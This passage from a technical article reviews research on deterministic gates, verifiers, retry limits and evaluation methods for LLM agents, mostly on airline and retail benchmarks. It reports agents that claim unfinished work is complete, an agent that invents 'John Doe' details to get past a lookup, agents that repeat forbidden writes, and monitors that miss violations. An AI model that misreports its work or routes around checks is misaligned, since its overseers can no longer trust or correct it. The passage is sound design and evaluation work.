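| Abstain | Leaves this part undone and says so | Evidence is missing, but the rest of the task doesn't depend on it |
| Stop | Ends the run and reports the failed check | Later steps need the rejected one, or the retries have run out |

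A retry works best when the reason given for a rejection states what the agent must do. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that tried to change a flight before identifying the customer. The rejection stated that the agent first had to verify the customer's identity, by passport or by email and ZIP code. The agent asked for those details and completed the change. If a ticket does not qualify for cancellation, however, no new proposal can succeed, so the reason should state that the refusal is final.

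An agent may not use the corrections a gate gives it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built gates that marked wrong figures in a financial report and told the next agent to use the corrected ones. In 87 of 266 cases, the next agent removed the wrong figure but didn't add the corrected one, so the report had neither. Singh and Pawar recommend putting the correct value directly into the agent's input. If code changes a proposed tool call, the gate should check the changed call.

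A rollback is necessary when other work already depends on the mistake. If the agent extracted a wrong fact at step 3, correcting it at step 20 leaves 16 steps that may have relied on it. The program also needs a rule for what the agent should remember after a rollback. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) proposes a design in which a rollback clears the error messages from the agent's working context but keeps the rejected versions in an archive. Emails and other actions that can't be undone should wait until the steps before them have passed.

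An agent can abstain from a rejected action, as VReAct's agent does when it declines to answer, and still finish the parts of the task it can. If a customer wants to change a seat on one booking and cancel another, and the gate rejects the cancellation, the agent can still change the seat and leave the cancellation to a person.

### Loops against a refusal

A gate is deterministic, so it will reject a repeated call again unless its inputs have changed. The program can store each rejection with the tool, the arguments and the facts that the rule used. If all of them match on the next attempt, the program can return the stored reason and count a repeat. Comparing only the tool and arguments would be too strict, because a cancellation rejected before the customer logged in may be allowed afterwards.

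Sah and colleagues provide some evidence on how agents respond to rejections. They ran two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. The verifier was a judge using the same model as the agent, and the agent had up to three attempts per turn. Over 95% of the 2,414 streaks of rejections were only one rejection long. In 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, the agent received three rejections in a row, and in each of these runs all three were for the same reason. A higher retry limit would probably not have helped these agents.

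Passing the verifier didn't guarantee that an agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues report that at most about a fifth of runs with an intervention succeeded under their policy-aware verifier, and far fewer in the harder retail settings. They conclude that agents struggle to recover from a block, but the agents also usually failed in runs without any rejection or tool error. Across both verified designs, 21.3% of those runs succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs with only rejections. Runs with both rejections and tool errors succeeded just 7.7% of the time, although harder tasks may produce more of both. The designs with planning and verification also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

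An agent may also look for another route to the same goal. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues treat this as a reason to check whole plans as well as single actions, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because nobody has independently replicated the study. In one of Sah and colleagues' unverified runs, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to share identifying details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, the tool accepted this, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. The agent was working around the customer's reluctance rather than a gate's rejection, but a gate that only required a successful lookup would have let it continue. A provenance rule requiring the name and ZIP code to come from the customer would have stopped it.

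### Fail-open and fail-closed

When a gate crashes, times out or loses access to the records it needs, a fail-open system allows the action and a fail-closed system refuses it. The same choice arises when the agent runs out of retries. Sah and colleagues' program accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections so that the run could continue, which amounts to failing open even though the gate was working.

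This gained them almost nothing, since only one of the 28 stuck runs went on to succeed. When Sah and colleagues rescored the recorded runs as if the program had stopped after the third rejection, they lost only that one success. RefineAct and the in-car checker also let an action through when their corrections run out, so developers who adopt such a system should look for this default.

Failing closed is safer for writes, but it can harm a customer. Suppose the airline's gate breaks down at 5 p.m. on 15 May and recovers at 7 p.m. At 5:30, the customer with booking JK9O19 asks to cancel, within the 24-hour limit, but a check at 7 p.m. would reject the request. The program should hold the request and record when the customer made it, so that the airline can still honour it. For a flight search, failing open makes more sense because there is nothing to undo.

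The program also needs to tell a refusal apart from a missing verdict:

```
allow        → run the tool
reject       → return the reason to the agent
no verdict   → hold writes, allow harmless reads, alert the operator
```

If the agent receives "rejected" after the gate crashes, it may tell the customer that policy forbids a valid cancellation. After a timeout, the program can run the gate again on the same call without involving the agent.

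### StateGate's staged loop

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, give a complete procedure for a workflow with several stages. Its purpose is to stop agents from skipping steps or claiming work they haven't done. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
for each stage:
    prompt = instructions for this stage
    repeat up to R + 1 times:
        run a new agent with prompt and this stage's tools
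        missing = required items not found on disk
        if missing is empty: leave the loop
        prompt = prompt + missing
    if missing is not empty:
        stop the run and write a failure report
    save progress
```

Suppose a stage has to analyse 178 source files and `R` is 2. The first agent writes 150 analyses and reports that it has finished. The validator, which is ordinary code, checks the files on disk instead of relying on this report. It finds that 28 analyses are missing, and the program lists them in the instructions for a second attempt. If that attempt leaves eight missing, the third receives a list of those eight. If the third attempt completes the set, the workflow moves on; otherwise the whole run stops.

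The agent therefore gets an updated account of what remains on each new attempt, whereas the stuck agents in Sah and colleagues' runs kept getting the same reason for rejection. The agent also can't skip ahead, because it has neither the instructions nor the tools for later stages. Before using the gates, the framework damages simulated output to check that each gate rejects it, which exposes gates that would pass anything.

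Huang and colleagues tested StateGate on one security audit with a hidden flaw in a login system. StateGate analysed all 178 files it had extracted and found the flaw in 66.5 minutes. Three other setups missed it. One of them had gates between stages but relied on the agent's own report that a stage was complete. It extracted 25,232 files and analysed 19. These results come from a single task, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often a gate sent a stage back. The retries may have contributed less than the separate instructions or the checks on disk.

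Huang and colleagues also derive a 100% compliance rate for rules enforced by code, regardless of prompt length, provided that no step in the checking fails. The gate can keep a run from advancing without the required files, but it can't make the agent produce them, so the procedure still needs its hard stop. The gate also can't ensure good work because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, an agent may open the right file, write the required analysis and reach the wrong conclusion.

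Another weakness is that when an interrupted run resumes, the procedure skips stages that have already passed and doesn't check them again. If someone has changed the files in the meantime, the saved verdict is out of date.

### The arithmetic of 50 steps

The choice of response can decide whether a gate helps at all. Suppose a workflow has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them later, the share of fully correct runs is

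`0.98^50 = 36.4%`

Now add a gate to every step that catches 80% of errors and wrongly blocks 2% of correct steps. Each attempt has four possible outcomes:

| | Gate allows | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 96.04% | 1.96% |
| Wrong step | 0.40% | 1.60% |

More than half of the rejections are false blocks, because correct steps are so much more common than wrong ones.

If every rejection ends the run, a run finishes only when the gate allows all 50 steps, which has a probability of `0.9644^50`, or 16.3%. The probability that all 50 steps are also correct is `0.9604^50`, or 13.3%. About 81% of finished runs are therefore correct, but far fewer runs finish.

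Retries can recover the lost runs. Suppose each retry is independent for both the agent and the gate. The agent tries each step until the gate allows an output, which is correct with probability `0.9604 / 0.9644`, or about 99.6%. Over 50 steps, this gives a success rate of 81%. The workflow needs about 52 attempts on average, so false blocks add very little work.

But a fixed rule doesn't get a fresh chance. If it wrongly blocks a correct action and the request stays the same, it will block that action on every retry. Each step then has a 2% chance of being impossible to complete correctly. On the other steps, retries still work, and the accepted action is correct with probability `0.98 / 0.984`. The success rate becomes

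`(0.98 × 0.98 / 0.984)^50 = 29.7%`

which is lower than without the gate.

| Setup | Runs that finish | Fully correct runs | Runs that finish with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 36.4% | 64% |
| Gate, stop at the first rejection | 16.3% | 13.3% | 3% |
| Gate, independent retries | 100% | 81% | 19% |
| Gate, false blocks recur | 36.4% | 29.7% | 7% |

The last row is for a program that stops when it reaches an impossible step. With unlimited retries, the agent might eventually propose a wrong action that the gate misses.

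With recurring false blocks, the gate breaks even at a false-block rate of 1.6% per step. This equals the share of steps on which it catches an error, 2% × 80%. In general, if the agent is right with probability `p` and the gate catches a share `v` of its errors, the gate increases the number of correct runs only if

`false-block rate < (1 − p) × v`

A more accurate agent therefore needs a gate with a lower false-block rate. If the agent were right 99.5% of the time, the same gate would break even at a false-block rate of 0.4%.

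A gate may be worth having even below break-even. Without one, 64% of runs finish with an undetected error. With a gate whose false blocks recur, only 7% do, and most of the other failed runs stop visibly. An airline might accept fewer completed requests in exchange for far fewer wrongful cancellations, but a company producing rough drafts might not.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same error rates, that one step's errors don't affect another's, and that the agent's mistakes don't recur. If the agent misreads a rule and repeats the same wrong proposal, and false blocks recur too, retries don't help and the success rate falls back to 13.3%. Real workflows lie between these cases.

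Advice to developers often uses a simpler formula. An O'Reilly article on multi-agent systems gives the reliability of a checked step as `p + (1 − p) × v`. With the numbers above, this is 99.6% per step and 82% for the workflow. The formula counts every caught error as corrected and leaves out false blocks, so it describes only the favourable case.

### The hallucination snowball

The arithmetic also relies on an error being equally easy to catch at every gate. Singh and Pawar tested this with a sequence of four agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings.

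In one example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a yearly increase from the wrong figure. The writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems, which makes the error seem plausible, and the reviewer approves the report because it is consistent.

Singh and Pawar inserted 346 wrong numbers into the researcher's output on 140 questions. At each stage, they tried to detect the errors both with a GPT-4o judge that saw no reference data and with code that compared the numbers with known correct values.

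| Output checked | Errors found by the judge | Errors found by code |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. A gate on extracted facts should therefore run before another agent transforms them.

A second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents, compared gate positions. The share of inserted errors that survived into the final report was 60.7% without gates, 58.4% with a check at the end, and 16.2% with gates at all three hand-offs. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to timing, but the end check also could only report errors, whereas the gates at the hand-offs passed corrections to the next agent. An end check that sent the report back for revision might have done much better.

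The results also show that extra gates add little protection when they miss the same errors. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. Multiplying the three gates' separate miss rates predicts that only 10.6% of errors would escape all three, but 23.1% did. Most errors that escaped the first gate, perhaps because of an unusual number format, also escaped the others.

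These gates were tested under favourable conditions. They compared figures with reference values, which a working pipeline would have to find in the filings, and most inserted errors changed a value by 15–40%. Only one of the 266 interventions (0.4%) rejected a correct value, but this rate is a share of interventions, so it isn't comparable with the 2% of correct steps in the 50-step example.

### Setting a retry limit

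The number of retries to allow depends on how often one attempt succeeds. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, analyse a pipeline in which a language model writes code and a proof that the code is correct. The work has to pass four stages in order. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability `δ`, the stage takes `1/δ` attempts on average, so the whole pipeline takes

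`4 / δ`

attempts. If some stages succeed more often than `δ`, the average is lower.

With `δ` at 0.5, a run takes eight attempts on average to get through all four stages. The paper describes this figure as a worst-case ceiling for planning, but a limit of eight attempts would cut off 36% of runs. Covering 95% of runs takes 13 attempts. The theorem guarantees that every run eventually succeeds only if retries are unlimited. With a limit of three attempts per stage, only 59% of runs would get through all four.

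The paper reports over 90,000 simulated trials that match the formula closely. The simulations drew the number of attempts from the same probability distribution as the theorem, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show that a language model's chance of success stays constant from one attempt to the next.

Thompson gives a formula for the limit on each step. If every attempt passes with probability at least `ε`, and all `K` steps should pass with probability `T`, the number of attempts per step has to be at least

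`ln(1 − T^(1/K)) / ln(1 − ε)`

For 50 steps and a target of 95%, this gives five attempts per step if `ε` is 0.8 and ten if it is 0.5. If a rule always blocks the correct action, `ε` is zero and no limit is high enough. Even with a limit of three retries per step, a 50-step run could make 200 attempts, so the program also needs an overall limit.

Thompson tested retries on 13 small models with up to 15 billion parameters. The models wrote code for three tasks, and hand-written tests served as the gate. After a failure, the model received the error message and could try again, up to three times. For models that could follow the required format, retries raised success rates by up to 66 percentage points over a single attempt, at 1.2 to 2.1 times the cost.

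Much of this gain may come from simply trying again. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, for example, improved from 48% to 98% on a cache-writing task, but three additional independent attempts would have raised 48% to about 93% even without error messages. The largest gain, StarCoder2's improvement from 0% to 66% on a password checker, is harder to explain. The reported average was 0.84 retries per run, but it would have been at least one if every first attempt had failed, as in the comparison runs. Something other than the retries may have differed between the two conditions.

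Some models didn't benefit. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B failed every run on two of the tasks and nearly every run on the third, with or without the gate. Phi4-Mini solved the cache task in 60% of single attempts and 58% of runs with retries, but never solved the password task. A developer should therefore measure the success rate for each kind of step before choosing a retry limit.

A further experiment shows how retries fail when the gate is faulty. Three Qwen models wrote their own tests and then had to write code that passed them. On a password task that required exact error messages, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 14% of runs and the two smaller ones in none. Thompson found that the generated tests often expected the wrong messages, so correct code could fail every time. Thompson recommends having a person review such tests before they become gates.

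### When another repair does harm

Repair can also damage work that was already right. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, calculate when another round is worthwhile. Let `b` be the probability that the current version is correct, `α` the chance that a repair fixes a wrong version, and `β` the chance that it breaks a correct one. One more repair changes the probability of being correct by

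`(1 − b) × α − b × β`

This is positive only when `b` is below `α / (α + β)`. If repairs fix 30% of wrong versions and break 10% of correct ones, the limit is 0.75. At `b` = 0.9, another repair would reduce the probability that the version is correct by six percentage points.

In the 50-step example, a rejected step still has a 55% chance of being correct. Repairing it therefore helps only if the agent's chance of fixing a wrong step is at least 1.2 times its chance of breaking a correct one. Under a strict gate, the program must retry the step or stop, but with a judge or an advisory check it can also keep the rejected version.

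Wu and colleagues' method, VRR-Stop, estimates these probabilities from labelled examples and repeated votes by a judge, and stops when the estimates no longer predict a gain from another repair. They tested it on 500 school maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B under deliberately mismatched prompts. Without repairs, 70.0% of final answers were correct. Forcing five repairs reduced this to 11.6%, while VRR-Stop reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 repairs.

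The 60.6-point gain is measured against a weak baseline, because compulsory repair keeps rewriting answers even after the judge has accepted them. Simply stopping once most of the judge's votes were positive gave 69.0%. VRR-Stop's advantage over making no repairs wasn't statistically significant. In a more favourable setting, five compulsory repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, slightly more than VRR-Stop's 84.5%. The right number of repairs depends on the model and the prompt, so a developer has to measure it.

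VRR-Stop also needs a judge that can tell correct answers from wrong ones. With a Llama judge that barely could, accuracy fell to 22.3%, compared with 80.3% without repairs. Wu and colleagues' fallback, VRR-Guard, keeps the existing version unless a new one gets at least five more of the judge's eight votes, and its accuracy was 79.3%. Repeated votes add nothing with a gate, but the program can still keep earlier versions and go back to the previous one if, for example, a repair to a piece of code fixes one test and breaks three others.

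### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that repeated attempts can complete a very long task under the right conditions. The paper's system, MAKER, used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has `2^20 − 1`, or 1,048,575, moves.

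Each call to the model covers a single move. The model receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER collects several answers and accepts the first one that leads every other by three votes. If each answer is right with probability `p` and the required lead is `k`, the chance of getting all `s` steps right is at least

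`(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)`

when the errors are independent. With `p` at 99.8%, a single answer per step has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of two gives a 1.5% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.2%.

MAKER also has a simple gate that discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, then asks again without giving a reason. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, though neither excess length nor a wrong format proves that the move is wrong. Meyerson and colleagues first tried correcting the format automatically, but this kept more bad answers than discarding them and asking again, and produced more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

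Several conditions made the result possible. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in advance, and each call contained everything the model needed for its move. The correct move was always more likely than any particular wrong one. The errors were also mostly unrelated. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step was wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds before an answer won. Discarding an answer had no consequences, because no move was made until the vote was over.

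An airline agent has few of these advantages. It has to work out the steps from a conversation, the customer may leave out or misstate facts, and a misunderstood rule can produce the same mistake in every vote.

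## Testing whether the gates help

The break-even calculation for a 50-step workflow used assumed error rates. To find out whether gates help a particular agent, a developer has to measure the real ones. That takes a set of tasks with known correct outcomes, such as a benchmark or a collection of past requests that staff have checked. A test can then follow these steps:

1. Run each task's known solution through the gates. A rejection means that either the rule or the solution is wrong.
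2. Run the same agent with and without the gates, and change nothing else.
3. Repeat every task several times, and measure how often all the runs succeed.
4. Count a run as a success only if its final state is right and no call broke a rule.
5. Check each gate's rejections separately, and count how many were correct.
6. Separate the tasks on which a gate fired, meaning that it rejected something, from those on which none did.
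7. Include tasks that the authors of the rules have never seen.
8. Include a control domain, where the gates should make no difference.

The test by Reddy and colleagues covers most of this procedure. They wrote four gates for the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. Two are the cancellation and baggage gates, a third blocks changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks writes to any record the agent hasn't read. The main agent was gpt-4o-mini, and gpt-4.1 simulated the customer.

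### Changing only the gates

Reddy and colleagues ran both conditions through the same code, which intercepts every tool call and applies any attached gates to it. With no gates attached, the interception does nothing.

Reddy and colleagues also had to delete rejected calls from the record before scoring. τ²-bench scores a run by repeating the agent's recorded calls on a fresh copy of the database, which has no gates. A cancellation that a gate had rejected could go through there, and the run would fail because of a write that never happened in the original run.

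In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) checked whether the intercepting code affects an agent even when the gates are off. With the same model and random seed, the average score on the airline tasks was 0.36 both with and without the code. But 14 of the 50 tasks had different outcomes: seven scored higher with the code and seven scored lower. Chance can therefore change the result on more than a quarter of the tasks, so one run per task isn't enough to judge a gate.

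Running the known solutions first shows whether the tasks are still possible. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Permission Denied* before testing coding agents under strict limits on network access, files and user privileges. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of 89 tasks, and they wrote a compliant solution for another 32. The other seven were impossible without breaking the policy. At the airline, this check would probably have exposed the faulty baggage gate before any agent ran.

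Even in a careful test, the gated agent learns something about the policy from the reasons given for rejections, which the ungated agent doesn't receive. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain may come from this feedback. A third condition, in which the gate returns only "rejected", would separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of rejection itself.

### Repeated runs and pass^k

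An average success rate hides how reliable an agent is. Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both succeed in 50% of runs, but the first solves half of its tasks five times in a row and the second only 3%. The measure pass^k captures this difference. If a task has `n` runs and `c` of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

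`pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

where `C(n, k)` is the number of ways to choose `k` runs from `n`. With three successes in five runs, pass^1 is 3/5, or 60%. There are ten ways to choose two of the five runs, and three of them contain only successes, so pass^2 is 30%. The benchmark then averages these values over all tasks.

Reddy and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition:

| gpt-4o-mini | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 |
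|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| With four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

The gates raised average success by 12.4 percentage points, and the number of tasks solved in all five runs rose from 4 to 13 out of 50. NOMOS, the rule compiler tested on the same 50 tasks, also improved repeated success more clearly than average success.

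The gates did not prevent most failures. Of the 250 runs without gates, 176 failed. If 78% of those failures were silent, the rate Reddy and colleagues found for this agent, then about 137 runs failed silently. The net gain with gates was 31 successful runs, less than a quarter of that number. Silent failures also include mistakes that none of the four gates checks for, such as booking the wrong flight.

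To estimate the uncertainty in the gain, Reddy and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew 50 tasks at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, kept each task's gated and ungated results together, and calculated the gain for the new set. They repeated this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the gains ranged from 4.0 to 21.2 points.

They then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task. Success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points, so the original result wasn't due to luck with the seeds. The range for the gain was 4.1 to 21.3 points, almost exactly as wide as before despite three times as many runs, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark. A developer who wants a more precise answer therefore needs to add tasks rather than run the same ones more times.

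### Where the gates fired

If gates cause an improvement, it should appear on the tasks where they reject something. Reddy and colleagues divided the tasks accordingly, both for gpt-4o-mini and for the much stronger gpt-5.2:

| Agent | Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, a gate fired | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, no gate fired | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% |
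| gpt-5.2, a gate fired | 18 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| gpt-5.2, no gate fired | 32 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The effect on the whole benchmark is roughly

`overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate fires × gain on those tasks`

For gpt-4o-mini, this is 0.52 × 19.2, or about 10 points. The remaining 2.4 points come from tasks on which no gate rejected anything, and the change on those tasks was small enough to be due to chance. The formula also shows why a result may not transfer to another airline or model, since the gates have little effect on an agent that rarely attempts a forbidden write.

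This division has a weakness because it sorts tasks by their gated runs. If the agent happens to attempt a forbidden write only in a task's ungated runs, the task goes into the "no gate fired" group and makes the gates seem to help there. A developer can avoid this by recording a separate set of ungated runs, replaying the gates over them, and sorting the tasks by whether a gate fires in the replay.

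With gpt-5.2, overall success rose from 61.2% without the gates to 71.6% with them. The range for this gain was 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated this test with new seeds, so they call the result suggestive. In 43 of 250 runs, the agent still attempted a write that the gates rejected. On three tasks, the gates fired and success fell, which Reddy and colleagues take as evidence of real harm.

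The gates' effect varied by task, which the averages don't show. In one task, a customer lied about the booking time to get a forbidden cancellation. The gated agents, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, succeeded in 16 of 16 runs, while no ungated setup succeeded more than once in 16. On another task, gpt-4o-mini kept trying actions that the gate blocked instead of finding a permitted plan, and it failed all five runs.

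### Auditing each gate

A set of gates can improve results overall even if one of them does harm. Reddy and colleagues audited five candidate gates, including a basic economy gate that they left out of the final set of four. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution also avoids the write, and as a false block otherwise. They also removed each gate in turn from the set of five and measured the change in average success.

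| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Change in success without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal made the results worse. Reddy and colleagues conclude that it accounts for almost all of the improvement, but the evidence for this is weak, because removing it lost only two points and the four gates together gained over 12. The passenger gate never made a mistake, yet the agent did better without it. There were so few rejections that chance may explain the difference, or the agent may have failed to recover from correct rejections.

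Even 161 correct rejections out of 161 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the count combines repeated runs of the same 50 tasks and an agent can attempt the same cancellation several times. The rejections must involve far fewer than 161 different reservations.

Reference solutions can also make a correct rejection look wrong. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes a case where the reference solution upgrades a basic economy ticket and then changes its flights. The agent tried to change the flights before the upgrade, and the gate refused, as the policy requires. Checking only whether the blocked call appears in the reference solution would count this as a false block. The comparison also has to account for the order of calls and the state of the record at the time.

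Comparing a gate with a second set of rules has the opposite problem, because it can miss false blocks. When Yu and colleagues compared their compiled airline rules with hand-written ones, the hand-written rules gave the same result for all 228 rejections in recorded runs. These included false blocks, because both sets contained the same mistake about cabin upgrades.

Someone therefore has to check the evidence behind at least a sample of the verdicts. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 writes and compared its results with those of their hand-written rules, on only the policy clauses that the rules covered. The two disagreed on 77 writes. The records showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these and the rules in three. Another 43 depended on how one reads the policy, mostly on whether a single confirmation covers several announced changes, and one stayed unresolved. Language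 models are useful for finding rejections to examine, but any errors they report need checking against the records.

A low rate of false alarms per call can also become a high rate per conversation. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a model-based guard checked 1,709 calls from 114 recorded runs and wrongly flagged two thirds of the compliant runs. Runs averaged about 15 calls, and a single false alarm was enough to flag the whole run. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 7% per call would produce this result. An audit should therefore report both how many correct calls a gate blocks and how many customers it affects.

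### Unseen tasks and control domains

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the airline's policy but tested them on the same tasks they had used during development. They used new seeds, but that doesn't show whether the gates would help on other tasks. The choice of tasks strongly affects the gain, which in the same experiment was 30.0 points instead of 12.4 on eight tasks selected for containing many of the targeted violations.

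The standard solution is to set some tasks aside, finish the rules, and only then run those tasks. This is difficult with 50 tasks, because testing on 25 would widen the range to about 12 points on either side of the result, and a gain as large as the one here would barely stand out from chance. Recorded customer requests are usually easier to collect in large numbers, though someone has to decide the correct outcome for each.

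A control domain tests whether the measurement itself produces a gain. Reddy and colleagues used eight tasks from the benchmark's retail shop, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. Of 64 runs, 40 succeeded without gates and 37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the loss came from a bug in the retail gates, which blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. The second control was BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. A gate that checked whether each call matched a known tool never fired in 200 tasks. The success rate was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it, so a difference of this size can appear even when a gate does nothing.

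The shop is a control only for the rules its tools enforce. Its tools don't check whether the customer has confirmed a change, for example, and Yu and colleagues found many writes there without proper confirmation. A confirmation gate could therefore help in the shop, although a gate on order status would duplicate the tool's own check.

In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) independently compare the two domains. They ran AgentSpec, the rule language with triggers and predicates, on four agents as one of their baselines. They attempted each of the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks once, and counted only successes without a violation.

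| Agent | Airline, without → with AgentSpec | Retail, without → with AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% → 50% | 20.2% → 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% → 36% | 34.2% → 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 26% | 31.6% → 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% → 56% | 46.5% → 37.7% |

Airline success rose for three of the four agents, while retail success fell for all four. Each agent attempted each task only once, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance. Still, the pattern matches Reddy and colleagues' finding that gates help most where the tools allow forbidden writes.

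Few benchmarks suit this kind of test. The tools have to accept forbidden writes, code has to be able to determine whether a rule is broken, the scoring has to detect a wrong final state, and the tasks have to sometimes lead the agent to break a rule. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with all four features and found none. The closest was WorkBench, a set of office tasks, but its cooperative requests rarely led an agent to break a rule.

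### A larger study with no significant reduction

Im's study used the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench too, and reached a less encouraging result. It covered 90 tasks, two agents (gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini), four setups and three repetitions, for a total of 2,160 runs. In three of the setups, a verifier examined each proposed write:

| Setup | What happens if the verifier objects |
|---|---|
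| No gates | No verifier runs |
| Verification | The program records the objection and executes the write |
| Correction | The agent revises the write up to twice, then the last version executes |
| Safe termination | The agent revises the write up to twice, then the program blocks it and ends the run |

Only the last setup can stop a write that the agent keeps proposing. Im calls a forbidden write a "premature commitment" and defines it as a write on a task whose reference solution contains no writes. This definition leaves out forbidden writes on tasks that also require a legitimate write.

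Without gates, forbidden writes occurred in 60 of 540 runs. Of these, 58 were airline runs (19.3% of all airline runs) and two were shop runs. Im then compared the runs without gates to runs with the strictest setup. For gpt-4.1 at the airline, nine runs had a forbidden write only without gates and another nine only with them, so the total didn't change. For gpt-4.1-mini, 11 runs had one only without gates and four only with them, so the total fell from 31 to 24 of 150 runs, which wasn't a statistically significant reduction.

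In the shop, the gates had almost nothing to prevent and may have done harm. With gpt-4.1, the decision about whether to write went from right to wrong in 17 runs when the gates were added, and from wrong to right in only four. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single test, but Im ran eight tests, and after correction for all eight this result wasn't significant either.

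The verifier in these gates was another language model, gpt-4.1-mini, rather than a deterministic predicate. It received the policy but only the last 20 messages of the conversation, each cut off after 800 characters. If that text was still longer than 6,000 characters, the program kept only the last eight messages.

Im traced two failures to this digest. In one, a customer asked for a permitted change to a pending order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, so the cut removed it. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because the conversation didn't confirm that the order was pending, and the program ended the run. In the other, the customer had authenticated early in the conversation, but the shorter digest left out those messages. The verifier rejected a valid cancellation and return because it found no authentication, and the agent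 gave up.

The problem was probably more common in the shop, where 59.4% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% at the airline. But Im confirmed the cause only in those two runs and didn't rerun the experiment with a repaired digest, so how much of the overall result it explains is unknown. It explains false blocks more readily than the forbidden writes that remained at the airline, because under the strictest setup those writes could execute only if the verifier accepted them.

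The study therefore tested a model verifier with incomplete information. A deterministic gate given the same digest couldn't have found the order's status either, but one that read the database would have. The same limit applies to the study by Sah and colleagues, whose verifier was also a judge. In most of their settings, fewer than 5% of runs succeeded without a violation.

### Scoring the runs

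Whether gates appear to help can depend on how the runs are scored. The benchmark's own score can count a run as successful even if it contains a violation. In Yu and colleagues' retail test, 52 of the 239 successful runs without a gate contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with one. With the gate, the ordinary success rate fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%, but the share of runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. That increase almost disappears under the looser reading of the confirmation rule, so developers have to decide how to interpret the rules before comparing results.

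When developers of a live service have no reference outcome, they often ask an LLM to judge the transcript. Im gave a gpt-4.1-mini judge all 2,160 transcripts twice. The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of runs, but it agreed with the benchmark's score in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark scored as failures. Because the judge approved most runs, a test scored this way would show high success with and without the gates, leaving little room for any measured improvement.

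Two people then labelled a sample of 120 runs without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. One was Im and the other a colleague from the same company. They disagreed on at least one question in 62 runs and settled those cases in a meeting. The final labels included 11 forbidden writes and 55 runs that were correct in every respect. The judges in this table read complete transcripts:

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
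|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
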